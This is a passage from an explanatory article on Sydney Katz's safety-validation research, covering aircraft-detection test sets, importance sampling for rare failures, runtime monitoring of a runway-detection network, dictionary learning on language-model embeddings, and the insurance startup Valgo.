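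For aircraft, they described the perception system with three numbers: the horizontal field of view, from 30 to 100 degrees, and two that set how the chance of detection falls with distance. The reference answer used 10,000 encounters at each of 3,528 settings, more than 35 million in all. They set γ at 0.3. The encounters came from the earlier study and all end in an NMAC without action, so this limit requires the system to prevent more than 70% of them. For ordinary flights, a collision rate of 0.3 would be absurdly high.

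Over five trials of each method, the smoothing bandit with the added step was the most efficient on both problems, and at least 95% of the settings it marked as safe were safe. A Gaussian process with batches of 100 simulations missed many safe settings near the limit. Batches of 5,000 solved this problem but made it much slower. The comparison favored the Gaussian process, since the researchers tuned it with a search that would take too much computation on larger problems.

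The error model matters more in this study than in the risk-driven one because it directly determines the answer. If real detectors perform worse than the model assumes, a setting on the safe list may be dangerous. Katz and colleagues therefore made the model pessimistic. They measured how often two real networks detected aircraft at each distance, then drew a straight line at or below the measured rates and assumed no detection beyond 1,000 metres. On 200 test encounters, the pessimistic models led to more NMACs than the networks they represented, as intended, but still ranked the systems correctly.

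That is a sensible precaution, but the line only has to stay below an average over many images, so a real detector could fall beneath it in bad light or against a confusing background. Researchers are also still working out how to derive such requirements. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studied how to link the safety assessment of a whole aircraft system to the performance its machine-learned parts need.

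### Testing detectors in different conditions

Katz also helped build a public test of how much conditions affect the detection of other aircraft. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides 72,000 labelled images of intruder aircraft, again from X-Plane 11, and a simulator that runs a detector through complete encounters. The images cover six types of cloud cover, three types of aircraft and the areas around four American airports in equal shares, at times from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Each image has a record of its conditions, so researchers can check how a detector performs in specific ones, such as late afternoons in Boston.

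The team trained a baseline detector on the full training set of 64,800 images and an alternative on 6,944 images taken in easy conditions, near Palo Alto before 3 p.m. with little cloud. They scored both by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more aircraft, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. The baseline scored 0.866 and the alternative 0.764. They also simulated 8,640 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without evasive action. With the baseline, 14.3% still ended in an NMAC, compared with 16.5% with the alternative.

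Smyers and colleagues concluded that detectors need varied training data. The overall scores alone can't establish this, because the baseline was trained on nine times as many images, and they were also more varied. The scores for each location are better evidence. The alternative scored only 0.035 below the baseline near Palo Alto, where its training images came from. The gap was about 0.15 in Reno and 0.16 in Boston, although it was just 0.04 in Oshkosh.

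The simulator also showed that a better detection score does not always mean fewer near collisions. The baseline's results for the three types of intruder were:

| Intruder | Detection score | NMAC rate | Share of time with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% | 28.0% |

The Boeing was by far the easiest to detect, probably because of its size, and it triggered the most alerts, yet its NMAC rate was no lower than the King Air's. With 2,880 encounters for each type, the difference between those two rates could be chance, but the much better detection brought no clear improvement in safety. This fits the idea behind risk-driven design, since extra detections help only if they come while there is still time to act. Across all conditions, higher detection scores still tended to go with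 fewer NMACs, so the usual score is informative.

The images in AVOIDDS are more varied, but they are still simulated. They are all set in daylight on 1 January, and the weather varies only in its clouds. Smyers and colleagues said that they could not guarantee coverage of everything an aircraft would meet in service, and that the difference between simulated and real images needed more study. The main harm they foresaw from their work was that someone might deploy a detector before it has been thoroughly trained and tested.

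## What has she taught, researched and built since her doctorate?

Since 2023 Katz has co-written a textbook on validation and taught the Stanford course that covers the same material. Her research has moved towards estimating how often a system fails, detecting perception errors during flight, and identifying what a neural network represents internally.

### The textbook and the course

Katz wrote *Algorithms for Validation*, an MIT Press textbook for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, with Kochenderfer, Corso and Moss. Kochenderfer had already co-written two textbooks of this kind, *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), with Wheeler, and a 2022 book on decision making. The validation book was available as a free PDF by JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language. A bookseller's advance listing for *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) gave the printed edition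 442 pages and a publication date of about 10 November 2026.

The book puts every validation problem into the same form, so that one system can go through many different methods. An engineer first builds a model of the system and its surroundings, then writes a specification, which defines what counts as a failure. The remaining methods all take the model and the specification as their starting point. In the aircraft encounter from Katz's thesis defence, they would answer questions like these:

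| Topic, in the book's order | Question about the encounter |
|---|---|
| Modelling | How do intruders move, and how often does the camera miss them? |
| Specification | How close is too close? |
| Falsification | Is there an encounter in which the system fails? |
| Failure probability estimation | How often will it fail? |
| Reachability analysis | Could any starting position in this set lead to a collision? |
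| Explainability | Why did the controller order a climb? |
| Runtime monitoring | Can the pilot trust the system's estimate right now? |

**Falsification** means searching for scenarios in which a system fails. Falsification and failure probability estimation both rely on sampling, which means running many simulations and examining the results. Three of the book's authors had earlier co-written a review of such methods, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020).

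Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* has the same structure. It starts with fitting models, checking them and specifying properties, then covers falsification and failure probability, and ends with formal methods such as reachability analysis.

### What a safety case needs

The organisers of Katz's webinar advertised it as covering systems for which "traditional testing alone may not be sufficient." Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) gave reasons for a similar view in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, where they wrote that engineers who design a machine-learned model for aviation "must also build a safety case around it". A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

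Formal verification and simulation can both supply such evidence, but engineers usually use them before deployment. Valentin and colleagues also wanted monitoring during use, because a network can give a wrong output with high confidence when an image is unlike its training images. More testing beforehand would reduce this problem, but engineers can only test conditions they have thought of or collected data on.

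The paper discusses European aviation guidance on AI as requirements for engineers to meet. Katz has made no known public statement on how governments should regulate AI or on catastrophic risks from it.

### Estimating how often a system fails

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability p is to run N independent simulations and divide the number of failures by N. When failures are rare, the relative standard error of the result, its typical error as a fraction of p, is about

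1 / √(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 of them. If the system fails once in a million runs, the engineer needs 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would take more than three years.

**Importance sampling** reduces the computation needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting the estimate for the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder climbs suddenly in one encounter in 10,000, and that the system fails in 1% of those encounters and in no others, so the true failure probability is one in a million. If an engineer changes the simulator so that half of all intruders climb suddenly, then in 20,000 runs about 10,000 intruders will climb, and about 100 of those runs will fail.

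The simulator made failures more likely, so each one must count for less. Its weight is the real probability of the climb divided by the climb's probability in the simulator, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure probability is therefore 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is still about 10%, but the engineer needed 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

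In general, if p(τ) is the real probability density of a trajectory τ and q(τ) is its density in the altered simulator, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(τ) / q(τ) over the trajectories that fail

This gives the right answer on average, provided that the altered simulator can produce every failure that could really happen. Choosing q is difficult because an engineer who doesn't know in advance how the system fails may make the wrong conditions common, and the estimate can then be worse than one from plain simulation.

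The choice is especially hard for a system that runs over time. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a fighter aircraft's controller over 200 steps with six random disturbances at each step, so one trajectory involves 1,200 random numbers. They used a small neural network that takes the current state as input and sets the probabilities for only the next set of disturbances, which avoids modelling all 1,200 numbers together. The weight of a trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of the disturbances' real density divided by their density under the network.

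Their algorithm, SPAIS, trains this network as it goes:

1. The network starts out close to the real distribution of disturbances.
2. The algorithm simulates a batch of trajectories with the network and stores each result and its weight for the final estimate.
3. It also keeps a set of example trajectories. A new trajectory may replace an old one, with a probability that favours trajectories close to failure and likely to happen in reality.
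4. It adjusts the network to make the examples in the set more probable, then returns to the second step.

The third step gives near misses partial credit because nearly every trajectory is safe at the start, which would otherwise leave the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The algorithm treats the controller as a black box, so it must run the system but doesn't need access to the controller's inner workings.

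Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four simulated systems. The first was a pendulum that random pushes could topple. The second was a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with imperfect perception of the pedestrian's position and speed. The third was the collision avoidance system from the AVOIDDS simulator, with a random intruder and perfect perception. The fourth was an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, with errors in its readings of the aircraft's orientation and rotation. They ran each method for ten trials of 50,000 simulations each. The errors below are averages, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

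| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain simulation | Better of two other importance sampling methods | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The trajectories help to explain the gains. The pendulum can fall left or right. SPAIS found both failures, but one of the older methods learned to topple it in only one direction, and its estimates were about half the true value. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. An engineer could use that finding to fix the system, in addition to the estimate of how often it fails.

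The improvement is large on three of the systems. On aircraft collision avoidance, the results varied so much between trials that the lead over the best older method could be chance. The "true" probabilities are also estimates, each from ten million plain simulations. For the pendulum, those simulations produced about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of about 7%, so the experiment can't show whether SPAIS is accurate to within less than that.

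Checking against plain simulation also limited the team to failures that happen a few times in 100,000 runs. They wrote that failures as rare as one in a billion could take billions of plain simulations. A method like SPAIS would be most valuable for failures that rare, but they did not test it on them. No sampling method can correct a wrong description of the real disturbances. In the invented example, if sudden climbs are ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the estimate is ten times too low.

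### Catching a mistake during landing

The landing system that Valentin and colleagues designed is an example of runtime monitoring. A camera photographs the runway during the approach, a neural network locates the runway's four corners in the image, and a calculation then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate. Training penalises errors that are large compared with that uncertainty, and uncertainties that are larger than necessary.

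The network locates a corner by scoring every cell of a coarse grid laid over the image. The system turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to compute a weighted average of the cells' positions, so its estimate can fall between cells. The researchers trained three standard networks this way on a public set of about 10,000 runway images and tested them on 1,261 others. Average errors were 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output stage. The predicted uncertainties were a little too small, and the researchers suggested increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

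The monitor adapts a technique from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses spare satellites to check whether one of its signals is faulty. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two spare coordinates for checking. The system uses the estimated position to compute where the corners should appear, then compares the results with where the network placed them. It scales the mismatches by the predicted uncertainties, squares them and adds them up. If the uncertainties are accurate, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. An alarm threshold of 9.2, for example, would then reject 1% of good images.

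In a typical fault the researchers had seen, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the mismatch is large. When they introduced this fault into the predictions for all the test images, the mismatch totals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The separation is convincing for that fault, but the researchers tested only one kind of fault, the kind the monitor handles best. If all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, a false position may fit them perfectly, and the monitor will accept it. Valentin and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and also called for more tests on real-world images. The weakness matters because one cause, such as glare or a misleading road beside the runway, could easily shift several corners together.

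### Separating the features inside a model

Katz has also worked on explaining language models, which is one part of validating them. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) says that understanding large models' internal representations is desirable before high-stakes use, to "validate their reasoning and detect potential biases in their world models."

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that the model stores more features than it has numbers, by letting the features overlap. Dictionary learning tries to separate them. It assumes that each embedding y is approximately

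y ≈ Dx

where the columns of D, the dictionary, are the features, and x lists how strongly each is present. Nearly all the entries of x must be zero. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, for instance, the method might describe each embedding with only 20 of them.

Researchers usually do this with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that calculate x from y in one simple step. Finding the best x exactly is extremely hard, so Katz and her co-authors wanted to know whether this shortcut gives poor results. They revived KSVD, an older algorithm that alternates between two tasks. First it keeps the dictionary fixed and builds x one feature at a time, choosing the feature that best matches the unexplained part of y. Then it keeps the choice of features fixed and improves the dictionary. The original was far too slow for language models. The new version updates many features in parallel and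 processes the data in batches, which cut one full run from an estimated 30 days or more to about eight minutes.

The researchers applied DB-KSVD to 2.6 million embeddings from each of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored the resulting dictionaries with six tests from a standard benchmark. On Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the basic type of sparse autoencoder on nearly every test and roughly matched newer types. It scored worse on the test of how well another AI model could describe the features in words, possibly because the dictionaries contained many near-duplicate features. Grouping the features into levels from general to specific reduced the duplication and improved those scores, but slightly worsened two others. DB-KSVD and sparse autoencoders also performed similarly on image models.

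Valentin and colleagues suggested that when two very different methods reach similar scores, both may be near the limit of what's possible. This is some evidence that sparse autoencoders don't lose much through their shortcut. It is weaker evidence that either method helps people understand models, since both assume that embeddings are sums of a few features and would share any error in that assumption. The study did not test whether someone could use the features to find a dangerous flaw.

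### Valgo: from failures to losses

Valgo's founders argue that insurers cannot price insurance for autonomous trucks and robots because insurers lack past claims data for them. The company says car insurers draw on more than 30 billion claims records, while these machines have almost none. Valgo says it builds probabilistic models of the routes, tasks and environments in which a machine will work, runs simulations, and turns the results into loss estimates for insurers.

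Valgo's home page, *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, lists the SPAIS paper among the company's research. It also lists *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), by Moss and others, which describes a method that builds a statistical model of a system from past simulations and uses it to choose the next ones. Valgo may well use such techniques, but it has not published how its product works.

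Even a perfect failure probability would be only part of a loss estimate. In its simplest form,

expected loss = number of trips × probability of failure per trip × average cost of a failure

In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), an underwriter warned that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxi companies lose in American courts. For example, suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year and crashes once in 100,000 trips, so the insurer expects ten crashes. If each costs $100,000, the yearly loss is $1 million. If one of the ten instead leads to a court award of $20 million, the loss is $20.9 million, even though the crash rate is the same.

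Valgo needs legal and claims data as well, because a simulator of roads and vehicles cannot estimate the cost of a verdict. It also has to work out who pays, since responsibility is increasingly divided between manufacturers and the companies that operate the machines, according to Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI*. An insurer needs to know which share its policy covers. It also has to hold enough money for years much worse than the average, because a faulty software update could make every truck in a fleet dangerous on the same day.

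Other companies have tried to price such risks without a long claims history. Simulytic, a Siemens venture, was already calculating risk scores for self-driving vehicles in January 2024 (Wood, 2024, *Simulytic's AV deployment data helps insurers create risk profiles*). Armilla, which insures companies against failures of their AI models, told Reuters that it uses data from testing deployed systems to estimate the probability of a failure and the resulting losses (*Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*, 2025).

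There is no independent evidence yet that Valgo's estimates are accurate. The company names no customers on its home page or its Y Combinator page, which gives its size as three people. In its launch post, it asked for introductions to insurers and robotics firms. Valgo could test its method on human-driven trucks, whose losses insurers already know. Accurate estimates for those trucks would support its models of routes and costs, but the behaviour of the autonomous driver would still need checking against claims as they come in.
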